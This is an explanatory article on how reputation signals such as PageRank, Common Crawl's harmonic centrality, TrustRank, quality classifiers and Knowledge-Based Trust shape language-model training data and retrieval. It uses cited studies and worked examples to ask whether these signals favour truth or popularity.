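# Does weighting data by source reputation make language models track truth or popularity?

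## What reputation, popularity and accuracy mean, and where each enters a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learns to write by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers collect trillions of words, mostly from the web, and train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system responds to a user's question by fetching documents, usually web pages, and adding them to the model's input. The answer can then draw on text that was not in the training data. For both pretraining and retrieval, someone has to decide which texts to use and how much weight to give them, because the web holds more text than developers want and much of it is spam, advertising or error.

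Developers can't check every page, so they rely on signs of good standing, such as the number of sites that link to a page or its resemblance to an encyclopaedia entry. Whether this moves a model towards true claims or merely common ones depends on which signal they use and when. "Reputation" covers several signals, which can conflict for the same source, and each is used at a different stage of making or running a model. A signal that helps at one stage may do nothing, or do harm, at another.

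### Terms that come apart

Source reputation is how well people or institutions regard a source, as measured by signals such as links, votes, citations, expert ratings or official standing. Popularity is how widely people read, link to or follow a source, or how often they repeat a claim. Source reliability is the share of a source's checkable claims that are true. Accuracy is whether a single claim, or a single answer from a model, is true. An outlet that is 90% reliable still gets one in ten of its checkable claims wrong.

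Links appear under both reputation and popularity because a link may endorse a site or just point to one that everybody uses. This ambiguity causes much of the trouble. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, measured how often each of 13.9 million web hosts (roughly, sites) lies on the shortest chain of links between two others. Facebook scored about eight times as high as the English Wikipedia. Anyone can post on Facebook, and the score doesn't depend on whether the posts are true.

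A news outlet's popularity doesn't always match its reliability. For an experiment on how models treat named sources, described in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) sorted news outlets into three levels of popularity and two of reliability. They found 22 outlets for each of the six combinations, including little-known outlets with high reliability ratings and very popular ones with low ratings.

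Those reliability levels came from expert ratings, because almost nobody has counted true and false claims outlet by outlet, although one line of work has tried to score websites by the accuracy of their facts. Where only such ratings exist, "rated reliability" is the accurate term. A rating is itself a reputation signal, and individual ratings can look odd. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) took scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, converted them to a scale from −10 to 10, and filled gaps with category averages. Wikipedia, which supplied 32% of all the rated citations in their data, scored −0.9, while the search portal bing.com scored 6.3. Neither score can safely be read as the share of a site's claims that are true.

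*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) borrows a distinction between presumed and reputed credibility from research on human trust. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a type of source, such as a government office or a social media account, while reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about the source. A model could learn both from its training text, and both could be wrong.

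### From crawl to answer

Reputation first matters before any model exists, when pages are chosen for download. Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a sample of the web and gives the copies away. In *Mixture of questions* (Hugo, 2023), a thread on the project's mailing list, Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explains that a domain's rank by harmonic centrality determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples. A site's harmonic centrality is the sum, over all other sites, of one divided by the number of links on the shortest path between the two, so a site one link away adds 1 and a site three links away adds a third. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, spammers find this measure harder to inflate than PageRank, an older method that counts links as votes.

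A host's centrality, or closeness to the rest of the web, is mostly a kind of popularity, and it is a weak guide even to what developers want. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Crawling the most central hosts first gathered between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling in random order, depending on which classifier defined quality. A crawler that knew each host's quality in advance would have gathered four to eight times as many. Centrality was a weak guide partly because English-trained classifiers score foreign-language sites erratically, and partly because central hosts hold both good and bad pages. The classifiers estimate how useful a page is for training, so the result bears on truth only indirectly.

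Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, extended the comparison to small trained models with 411 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A model trained on pages from a simulated crawler that favoured pages with many incoming links reached 69.5% of the benchmark score of a model trained on an ideal selection. A model trained on pages from a random crawl reached 78.1%.

Developers then discard most of the crawl. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) started from 200 billion documents and kept 1.4% of them. Simple rules removed non-English pages, pages of unsuitable length and repetitive text, and other software removed duplicates. A quality classifier, a small trained model that scores documents by their resemblance to chosen examples, then kept the top tenth of what was left. The people who pick the examples therefore decide what counts as good standing, and no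 step checks whether a document's claims are true.

Li and colleagues also tried filtering pages by link reputation. Models with 1.4 billion parameters had a benchmark score of 26.1 when trained on the top fifth of pages by PageRank, compared with 27.5 without that filter and 30.2 with the best classifier. Two years later, Badoni and colleagues tested a measure closely related to PageRank and also found no gain (39.6, compared with 39.8 for random selection, on a different average of the tasks).

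A text that passes the filter may enter training once, several times or hardly at all. The sampling weight of a source is how often training draws on it relative to its size. Developers have most openly favoured reputable sources when setting these weights. Li and colleagues tested a mixture that took 67% of its text from Common Crawl and 33% from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and computer code. Adding these sources to a loosely filtered web corpus raised the trained model's score from 23.7 to 25.9. Adding them to Li and colleagues' own strictly filtered corpus lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.5, so the value of giving Wikipedia more weight depends on what text it replaces.

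More recent practice is finer-grained. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, describes setting each topic's share of the data separately from how often passages within a source appear. Higher-scoring passages are repeated more often, which worked better in the report's tests than simply discarding everything below a threshold score.

Favouring well-connected sites can also reduce a model's factual accuracy. Badoni and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on only central (well-connected) hosts, only peripheral hosts, or a random selection. On tests of factual knowledge, the models trained on central hosts scored 33.9%, those trained on the random selection 34.2%, and those trained on peripheral hosts 35.4%. The gaps are small and the models are tiny by current standards, so the result is only suggestive. Peripheral sites may plausibly carry specialised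 facts that central ones leave out.

Pretraining turns all these proportions into probabilities. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. Suppose 80 passages give an inventor's birth year as 1912, and 20 otherwise identical passages give 1921. If the model assigns probability *q* to 1912 and 1 − *q* to 1921, the average loss is −0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.8, whichever year is correct.

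Sampling weights act on this sum like extra copies. If 1921 is correct and developers draw on its source five times as often, the counts become 100 for 1921 and 80 for the wrong year, and the model gives 1921 a probability of 56%. If they favour the other source instead, the probability of the wrong year rises to 95%. Real passages also differ in style, wording and site name, so a model can learn that one year tends to follow in one kind of text and the other year in another. It is then uncertain which year the model will produce when a user asks.

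Reputation can also enter after training, through retrieval. A search component finds candidate pages, a reranking step reorders them, and the model reads those at the top. Ordinary search engines favor popular sites, and AI search often does so less, though not uniformly. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared three Google systems in December 2025 on 7,439 queries for which all three returned sources. The top-ranked source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary Google Search, 40.0% in AI Overviews (the summaries Google places above its results) and 32.6% in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

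Other products differ in how popular their sources are. Zhang and colleagues found that the sites Google returned had a median popularity rank of 746, where 1 is the most popular site on the web. The median was 713 for the sites that ChatGPT cited with GPT-5 and 3,805 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), the median rank ranged from 1,124 for a GPT model with a search tool to 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar, with ordinary search results in between.

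Less popular sources are not necessarily more reliable. On questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search had medium or low credibility ratings, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. About half of the sources had no rating, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that using less famous sites made the AI systems' sources more reliable.

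Finally, there may be a knowledge conflict, in which two pages disagree or a page disagrees with what the model learned in training. No explicit rule resolves the conflict. The model produces its next token from all of its input and parameters, and a source's name is one more piece of text that may or may not change the result. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and found that answers moved slightly more for popular outlets than for reliable ones, but not much for either.

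### Weighted votes: a worked example

To see how good weighing works, suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and we have no reason to prefer either, so the prior odds are even. One careful source, right 90% of the time, reports A. Three careless sources, each right 60% of the time, report B.

Probability theory combines the reports by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio for each one, which is the chance of seeing that report if it is true divided by the chance of seeing it if it is false. The careful source contributes 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in favour of A. Each careless one contributes 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in favour of B. If all four are independent, meaning that one source's mistake makes another's no more likely, the odds for A are 9 / 1.5³ = 2.67, a probability of 73%. A head count picks B by three votes to one. Six independent careless sources would be needed to outweigh the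 careful one.

Suppose instead that the three careless sources all copy a single original that is right 60% of the time. Because of this source dependence, their three reports provide only as much evidence as one. The odds for A become 9 / 1.5 = 6, a probability of 86%, even though B still leads the head count three to one.

Now suppose that the reputation ratings are wrong. The careful source is obscure and is rated at 60%, while the three others are large and well linked and are rated at 80%. Each of the three now contributes 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in favour of B. If the sources are treated as independent, the odds for B are 4³ / 1.5 = 42.7, or 98%. Ignoring reputation and rating all four sources at 60% would have given B only 69%. Bad ratings can therefore be worse than none, because they add confidence to the error. Spotting the copying and counting the three sources as one only partly corrects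 this, since B still gets 73% with the same bad ratings.

Reputation therefore helps a model track truth under two conditions. The ratings must track accuracy, which is a stricter requirement than tracking usefulness, fame or a respectable style. And sources that agree must be independent of each other, or whatever weighs them must identify copies and discount them.

The independence condition is hard to meet on the web, where copying is easy. The corpus that Li and colleagues built held 3.8 trillion tokens after a round of duplicate removal. Removing exact copies across the whole corpus would have left about 2 trillion, and removing near copies about 1 trillion. Deduplication software matches wording, so it misses a claim that ten sites have taken from one press release and reworded. Each of those ten versions still counts in next-word training.

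Retrieved pages can also appear to agree when they do not. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim.

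## PageRank: links counted as votes

The owner of a web page can put any words on it, so a search engine that ranks pages by their words alone is easy to fool. Links are harder to fake, because many of the links to a page come from other people. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) presented Google, a prototype search engine that covered at least 24 million pages and relied heavily on links. A page's link score, called PageRank, increases with every page that links to it, and increases more if the linking page has a high score itself. Related measures now help determine which pages reach the training data of language models.

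### The random surfer

Brin and Page explained the score with an imaginary "random surfer" who starts on a random page and keeps clicking. At each step, with probability *c*, the surfer follows one of the links on the current page, choosing among them at random. With probability 1 − *c*, the surfer gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. The standard value of *c*, the damping factor, is 0.85. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there after a long time. On a web of *N* pages, the score of page *p* is

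PR(*p*) = (1 − *c*)/*N* + *c* × [sum of PR(*q*)/L(*q*) over all pages *q* that link to *p*],

where L(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. Since the scores depend on each other, a computer gives every page the same score at first and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

Scores here are given in multiples of 1/*N*, the average score if every page has at least one outgoing link. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. If it links to one other page, it passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. A page that scores 100 and has 50 outgoing links passes on 0.85 × 100/50 = 1.7 through each. One link from this page is therefore worth about 13 links from pages like the first.

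Masterton and Olsson (2017) point out in *From Impact to Importance* that the random surfer only describes a page's position in the web of links. It doesn't measure the page's quality. Brin and Page also drew an analogy with scientific citation, writing that pages "well cited from many places around the web are worth looking at". Google later described a link as a vote by one page for another. If the analogy holds, PageRank pools the judgements of millions of site owners, and pages with high scores should tend to be better in some way that matters outside the web, such as being authoritative or true. Masterton and Olsson note that much of what Google's founders wrote fits either reading of PageRank, as a measure of position or of quality.

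### Condorcet's theorem and its premises

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that gives the voting analogy some support. Suppose that a group must choose between two answers, that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters judge independently. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 voters 99.9% of the time. The effect reverses when the probability is below one half, so if each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong.

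*Linking as voting* (Masterton, Olsson and Angere, 2016) proved similar theorems for links. In its basic model, every page has an "importance" between 0 and 1, and each other page links to it independently, with a probability that rises with its importance. As the web grows, the share of pages that link to a given page approaches that probability, by the law of large numbers, so ranking pages by their number of incoming links comes to match ranking them by importance. PageRank gives the same ranking, because in this model it becomes proportional to the number of incoming links.

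Site owners need very little competence for this to work. Suppose that each site links to a good page with probability 0.0011 and to a worse one with probability 0.0010. The good page will have more links about three times in four on a web of 100,000 sites, and more than 98% of the time on a web of a million.

Even if their premises hold, the theorems don't show that PageRank is better than counting links. PageRank differs from a simple count because it gives extra weight to links from high-scoring pages, and an obvious reason for that weight is that the owners of important pages are better judges. The three researchers built this idea into an extended model, but their theorem for that model covers only simple link counts. They proved the result for PageRank in the basic model, where all site owners judge equally well and the extra weight makes no difference in the end.

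The competence premise also depends on the meaning of "importance", which Masterton and Olsson say they deliberately left vague. Their proof would work equally well if it meant entertainment value. For links to track truth, site owners must be more likely to link to an accurate page than to an inaccurate one on the same subject, and many links involve no such judgement. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) inspected 1,000 sites from across the range of PageRank scores. Thirteen were targets of banner advertisements and had no useful content, and their high scores came entirely from automatic links. Another 37 belonged to organisations such as hosting companies, and most of the links to them were also automatic ("Site hosted by ..."). Google researchers later examined truth more directly by scoring websites on factual accuracy and comparing those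 scores with PageRank.

Independence is even harder to defend. People link to pages they have seen, and they are more likely to see pages that already have many links. Masterton and Olsson discuss an influential model by the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, in which a new page links to existing pages with probability proportional to the links they already have. The model reproduces a feature of the real web, where pages with ten times as many incoming links are roughly 125 times rarer. But page quality has no effect on links in this model, so PageRank cannot count them as votes for quality. The importance model can reproduce the same pattern only if importance has the right distribution, an assumption that Masterton and Olsson admit looks ad hoc.

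Copying can badly distort the count. Suppose two equally good pages start with one link each, and each new link goes to one of them with probability proportional to the links it already has. In the long run, the first page's share of the links is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. Half the time, one page ends up with more than three times as many links as the other. Adding more links doesn't correct this, because later links mostly preserve chance differences among the early ones. Search engines that rank by links strengthen the effect, since a high rank brings visitors and some of them add links.

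Real linking presumably mixes judgement and copying. Masterton and Olsson propose "dual" models that combine the two. They conjecture that some such model would both resemble the real web and justify PageRank, but leave the proof to future work. In the two-page example, suppose that one site owner in ten judges independently and picks the better page 55% of the time, while the other nine copy. The better page's expected share of links approaches 55%, but the number of links has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the effect of an early lead. If half of the site owners judged independently, fourfold growth would be enough. The defence of link ranking therefore depends on how much independent judgement the web contains, which nobody in this debate has measured.

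### Link farms and paid links

Independence fails completely when one person owns all the voters. A link farm is a group of pages that someone creates to raise the score of a single target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best layout. A number of boosting pages, *k*, link to the target and to nothing else, and the target links back to them. Suppose that no outside page links to the farm. Let *t* be the target's score and *b* the score of each boosting page, again in multiples of 1/*N*. The PageRank formula gives

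*b* = (1 − *c*) + *ct*/*k*

*t* = (1 − *c*) + *ckb*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *t* = (1 + *ck*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 0.85 and *k* = 1,000, the target's score is 851/1.85 = 460. This is 460 times the score of an average page, even though only the target's owner has linked to it.

The farm as a whole gains no score. Its boosting pages score 0.54 each, and all 1,001 pages together score 1,001, the same as 1,001 average pages. The layout only concentrates that score on the target page. The links back to the boosting pages matter because they keep the random surfer inside the farm. If the target had no outgoing links, it would score only 128. Each further boosting page adds about 0.46 to the target's score, so the only limit on that score is the cost of making and hosting pages.

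Links from real sites make a farm more effective. Spammers can get them by posting on unmoderated message boards or slipping a page into a web directory. A link from the well-connected page in the earlier example, which scored 100 and had 50 links, would add 6.1 to the target's score, the same as adding 13 more boosting pages.

Spammers can also combine their farms. If two farms have 1,000 boosting pages each, and their targets link only to each other, each target scores 851 instead of 460. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina note that some of these alliances are based on a financial agreement between a client and a service provider, which makes them a form of paid linking. *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, a post on the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, objected that good spammers no longer connect their own pages and instead collect links from as many pages as possible.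 But Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that spammers already widely used all the techniques in their paper. The disagreement matters little for PageRank, since both methods raise the score.

Volunteers can have a similar effect without a link farm. In a "Google bomb", many site owners link to one page using the same words, so that a search for those words brings it up. In 2003 bloggers used this method to make George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure". Each link came from a real person with a real site, so a check for fake sites would have found nothing wrong. The bomb worked because the bloggers coordinated their links, but the voting argument assumes that site owners choose their links independently.

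### TrustRank: starting from trusted sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank, a defence against spam that changes only where PageRank's surfer jumps. They assumed that good pages seldom link to spam, because their owners have little reason to. A person first checks a small set of sites and approves the good ones as seeds. The surfer follows links as before, but each random jump leads to a seed instead of to any page on the web. A link farm that can't be reached from a seed by following links scores zero, however large it is.

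They tested this on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. To find seeds from which the surfer could reach much of the web, they ran PageRank backwards, so that a site scored highly for its outgoing links. They took the top 25,000 sites, kept the roughly 7,900 that appeared in a major web directory, and inspected the first 1,250 by hand. They approved 178, each of which had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable organisation, such as a government body, a university or a company. The ranking therefore favoured official standing from the start, and links passed that advantage on to other sites.

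To compare TrustRank with PageRank, the researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total scores. The first group held 86 sites and the second 665. They inspected 50 sites from each group. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sites in the second group and half of those in the ninth and tenth. When they ranked the sites by TrustRank instead, using groups of the same sizes, they found virtually no spam in the top five groups. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by an average of seven groups under TrustRank.

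The method worked much less well further down the ranking. In the top ten TrustRank groups taken together, 86% of the sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those ten groups contained only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank could not distinguish good from bad among them. One researcher did all the classifying, which leaves room for bias. He also left out 43 sites he could not evaluate, mainly East Asian ones without an English translation.

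"Good" in this experiment meant only that a site was not built to deceive search engines. The 13 banner-advertisement sites with no useful content counted as good, and a site full of errors could too. TrustRank removed a kind of manipulation that makes link scores meaningless, but it did not test whether the remaining sites were accurate.

Google's published policies now classify buying or exchanging links to raise a site's ranking as spam, and Google may demote or remove sites that do it. This makes paid links riskier, but the policies do not show how many go undetected.

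### How links choose the sites that models train on

Developers of language models who use Common Crawl also inherit its link ranking. Baack (2024) found in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, that 64% of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's data. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told him that the crawl is a very small part of the web. Nagel (2023) reports in the lecture slides *Common Crawl* that an average monthly crawl captured 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses.

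Common Crawl has always used some ranking to choose among those addresses. From 2008 to 2012 it calculated PageRank. From 2013 it relied on rankings and addresses donated by the search engine blekko, partly to avoid spam. Since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), a post on Common Crawl's own blog, confirms that this measure still sets crawl priority.

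A site's harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/distance over all other sites, with distance normally measured along paths that lead to the site. Unlike PageRank, it takes no account of how many separate paths lead to a site or how important the linking sites are.

This makes link farms almost useless. Suppose that 60 million sites can each reach a site in four steps, which gives it a score of 60 million × 1/4 = 15 million. A farm of 1,000 new sites that all link to it directly adds only 1,000. But one new link from a site that those 60 million can reach in two steps shortens every path to three steps and raises the score to 20 million. Harmonic centrality therefore protects against somebody who owns many obscure sites, but not somebody who can get one link from a very central site.

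Search marketers have noticed these scores. Burns describes a free tool, built by the consultant Metehan Yesilyurt, that lets site owners look up the rank of about 18 million domains. He advises them that one link from the core of the web may raise their centrality more than dozens from isolated sites. Burns works in search marketing for a software company, so he is not a neutral observer, but his advice is consistent with how the score is calculated. As more people work to raise the score, it may become a less reliable sign of anything other than that effort.

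Harmonic centrality leaves out more than PageRank does. It ignores a page's content and why anyone linked to it. Common Crawl also counts links to images, scripts and web fonts, so a site that supplies fonts to other sites gains centrality without anyone recommending its content. The score also belongs to a whole domain, so a blog benefits from its platform's rank even if it attracted none of the links behind that rank. In the rankings Nagel shows, the blog platforms WordPress.com and Blogspot come 18th and 24th, well ahead of Stanford University at 78th, and each hosts more than five million subdomains, most of them presumably blogs.

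A domain's rank determines how many of its addresses Common Crawl may collect. In 2022, the limit rose with rank from 1,000 for a domain in the long tail to 35 million for a top domain. A high rank doesn't guarantee that pages are included. The crawler obeys site owners who refuse access, so the collection lacks much of social media. Common Crawl calculates the ranking from the links in three monthly crawls and uses it to steer the next three, so each ranking influences the data behind later ones. The ranking excludes links on pages that the crawler did not visit.

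The change of measure did not keep spam out either. In October 2017 the crawler collected 56 million pages from a spam cluster, 1.5% of that month's crawl. The pages came from 70,000 domains, an average of 800 each, so the cluster probably got in because it had so many domains, not because they ranked highly. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains per domain and looking for low-ranked domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. Nagel considers some spam acceptable because it is part of the web.

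Central sites are crawled more often, so they have more copies in the archive and probably more weight in training data before filtering. It is unclear whether this makes chatbots favour those sites. Burns notes that the most central domains, including Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia, are also among the ones language models cite most often. He suggests that the main reason is real authority, but that overrepresentation in training data and good performance in live retrieval may also contribute. He does not separate the effects of these three causes. People can also manipulate retrieval directly by placing pages where a chatbot will fetch them.

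### Crawling by predicted training value

If a crawler can fetch only a small part of the web, developers might prefer it to look for useful text instead of well-linked sites. Yu and colleagues tested this idea with Craw4LLM, a crawler that fetches each newly discovered page, scores it with the quality classifier from DataComp-LM, and adds it to a queue ranked by score. In each round, the crawler moves the 10,000 highest-scoring pages from the queue to the training set and follows their links to find new candidates.

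The researchers simulated this on 900 million English pages, starting from 10,000 random ones and stopping at 20 million. They also ran a crawler that put pages with many incoming links first, as a stand-in for PageRank, and another that chose pages at random. They then trained a small model on each collection. The model trained on Craw4LLM's pages reached 95.3% of the benchmark score from an ideal selection, well above the random and link-based crawls. When the two other crawlers collected twice as many pages and kept the better half, the random crawl reached 87.7% and the link-based crawl 83.3%.

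The Craw4LLM paper extrapolates that the link-based crawler would need 96 million pages to match what Craw4LLM achieved with 20 million, which is 21% as many. The 21% excludes other pages that Craw4LLM had to fetch in order to score them. Counting every page it visited, Craw4LLM needed 48% as many.

On five tests of world knowledge, where guessing scores 0, the model trained on the link-based crawl scored 0.167, compared with 0.193 for the random crawl and 0.249 for Craw4LLM. These tests measure accuracy more closely than the overall average does, but they show what a model can recall, not whether the pages it learned from were true.

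The comparison favors Craw4LLM, because the classifier that guided it also defined the ideal selection. The 900 million pages came from the central index of a commercial search engine, which had presumably already removed much of the spam. A random crawl of the open web would probably do worse. The link-based crawler only roughly imitates Common Crawl, which ranks whole domains by harmonic centrality and spreads its budget across tens of millions of them. Ostendorff's simulation is closer to Common Crawl's practice. It used harmonic centrality at the level of hosts, and crawling central hosts first gave mixed results.

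Yu and colleagues also found that, although the number of links to a page had little relation to its classifier score, pages with high scores tended to link to other high-scoring pages, and the relation persisted two links away. TrustRank relied on a similar tendency of honest sites to link to each other. Both methods start with pages that a person or a classifier has judged to be good and use links to find more like them, so their results can be only as accurate as that first judgement.

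Once pages have been crawled, their links are less useful than their text for choosing training data. On Badoni and colleagues' factual-knowledge tests, selecting pages by a PageRank-like score gave 34.8%, barely above the 34.2% for random selection. Selecting them with the DataComp-LM classifier, which uses only the text, gave 38.9%. Combining the classifier with an equal mix of central and peripheral sites raised the score to 39.7%, so the small gain from link data came from including poorly connected sites alongside central ones.

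## Knowledge-Based Trust: scoring websites by their facts

Links show how other people treat a site, but checking the site's factual statements is a more direct test of its reliability. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried this at Google in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. Their software extracted factual statements from more than two billion web pages, estimated which were true, and scored each site by the estimated share of its statements that were correct. The score does not penalize a site for covering few facts if those facts are correct.

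Scoring sites by their facts is difficult because nobody has a complete list of true facts to check them against. The best evidence for most facts is that reliable sites state them, but the best evidence that a site is reliable is that its facts are true. "Knowledge-Based Trust" handles this circularity by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it, an approach known as truth discovery.

### Votes weighted by accuracy

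Each extracted statement is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The subject and predicate form a question, and the object is the answer. The model assumes that every question has one true answer and *n* false ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A* and each false answer with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*.

A source is therefore *nA*/(1 − *A*) times as likely to give an answer if that answer is true as it is if some other answer is true. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of these ratios into addition, so each source casts a vote with the weight

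ln(*nA* / (1 − *A*))

and the votes for each answer add up. A source that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5 if there is one false answer, but by 15 if there are ten, because independent sources that make mistakes will then seldom make the same one. A source that is right one time in eleven does no better than random guessing among eleven answers, and its vote has a weight of zero.

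The calculation first gives every source the same accuracy, 0.8 by default. It then adds up the votes for each answer and converts the totals into probabilities. A source's new accuracy is the average probability of the answers it gave. The new accuracies reweight the votes, and the process repeats until the estimates settle.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the voting step with six pages that give Obama's nationality, four as USA and two as Kenya. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten false answers, each vote has a weight of ln 15, or about 2.7. USA then totals 10.8, Kenya totals 5.4, and the nine answers that no page gave get 0 each. Raising *e* to each total and dividing by the sum of the results gives USA a probability of 99.5% and Kenya 0.4%.

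Suppose that two of the USA pages also give somebody's birth year, and that both Kenya pages give a different year for the same person. In the first round, each year gets a probability of 49%. The estimated accuracy is then (0.995 + 0.490)/2 = 0.74 for the two USA pages and (0.004 + 0.490)/2 = 0.25 for the Kenya pages. Because of this difference, which comes from their answers to the earlier question, each USA page's vote has a weight of 3.4 in the second round and each Kenya page's vote has a weight of 1.2. This raises the probability of the birth year on the USA pages to 98%.

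### Errors made in reading the page

All this assumes that the software correctly extracts what each page states. Google used 16 extraction programs, and earlier work by the same group had found that the programs made far more errors than the pages did. One program might look for the pattern "A, the president of B" and record B as A's nationality, which is wrong when B is a company. A method that attributes such errors to the page will give low scores to accurate sites.

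In a fuller version of the Obama example, five programs read eight pages, two of which don't mention his nationality. The programs report USA and Kenya 12 times each. Counting each report as a vote would produce a tie, even though twice as many pages state USA.

The model therefore has a separate layer that estimates whether a page really contains a triple. It gives each program two probabilities, *R* for reporting a triple that is on the page and *Q* for reporting one that isn't. A program adds ln(*R*/*Q*) to the evidence that the page contains the triple if it reports it, and ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*)), which is normally negative, if it doesn't. The best program in the example has *R* = 0.99 and *Q* = 0.01, so its report adds 4.6. The worst is equally likely to report a triple whether or not the page contains it, so its reports add nothing. The pages vote on the true answer only after this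 step. A doubtful extraction has less influence on both the vote and the page's score.

### Accurate sites with few links

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion triples collected by July 2014. They could score only 5.6 million of the 26 million websites, because a site needed at least five extractions that the model gave a high probability of being correct. Just over half of the scored sites had an estimated accuracy above 0.8.

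Knowledge-Based Trust checked its estimates against Freebase, a large, collaboratively built database of facts. It counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, counted it as false if Freebase gave only other answers to the same question, and left it out if Freebase had no answer. This settled 26% of the triples. Another 20% counted as false because they were obviously impossible, such as an athlete weighing more than 1,000 pounds.

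The researchers plotted the new score against PageRank for 2,000 random websites and found the two "almost orthogonal", meaning that a site's score on one gave almost no indication of its score on the other. *Data Fusion* (2015), an overview of truth discovery, likewise notes that trust derived from links is not directly related to a source's accuracy.

Gossip sites showed the difference most clearly. Of 15 that the researchers examined, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half of all scored sites were above 0.8, so a gossip site could score close to 0.8 and still fall in the bottom half. The score also depends on whatever simple facts the software can extract, such as birthplaces, which may be a poor measure of the gossip's accuracy.

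The researchers also looked for accurate sites that link-based rankings would miss. They sampled 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and checked ten triples from each by hand. They judged 85 sites trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 15 of the 100 failed because the sampled facts were trivial or off the site's main topic, or because the software had misread the page, not because the facts were wrong. So the score found sites whose simple facts were correct, many of them with few links. But a Hindi film site can also score well by repeatedly stating that its films are in Hindi.

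### When sources share a mistake

Knowledge-Based Trust infers truth from agreement between sites, so a mistake that many sites share can look like a fact. Suppose one site gives a correct answer and two others give the same wrong answer, because one copied it from the other. With the default accuracy of 0.8 and ten possible false answers, each vote multiplies an answer's odds by 40. The wrong answer gets 40² = 1,600 and the right one 40, so the method gives the wrong answer a probability of 97%. In the next round, the estimated accuracy of the two wrong sites rises and that of the correct site falls, which strengthens the error and affects the sites' votes on other questions.

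Freebase can interrupt this process. In some tests, Dong and colleagues set each source's starting accuracy by its agreement with Freebase instead of using 0.8 for all. This roughly halved the average squared error in the estimated probabilities, from 0.105 to 0.054. But it also favored sites that agree with Freebase. Where Freebase is wrong, a site that gives the right answer gets a lower starting accuracy. The test would not reveal this problem, because Dong and colleagues also measured the error against Freebase. An outside database protects against common web errors but not against its own, so the method's accuracy still depends partly on choosing a reputable source.

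The model also assumes that all false answers to a question are equally likely. In practice, some mistakes, such as old addresses, common misspellings and popular myths, are more common than others, so even independent sources will share them more often than the model predicts. A variant uses the observed frequency of each answer instead, but the researchers had not found a good way to combine it with the extraction layer, and it gave worse results in that combination.

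### Detecting copies through shared errors

Six years earlier, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) had introduced the same voting weight in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, together with a way to detect copying. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true answer, because two careful sources will often find the one true answer independently but will rarely pick the same false answer out of many by chance.

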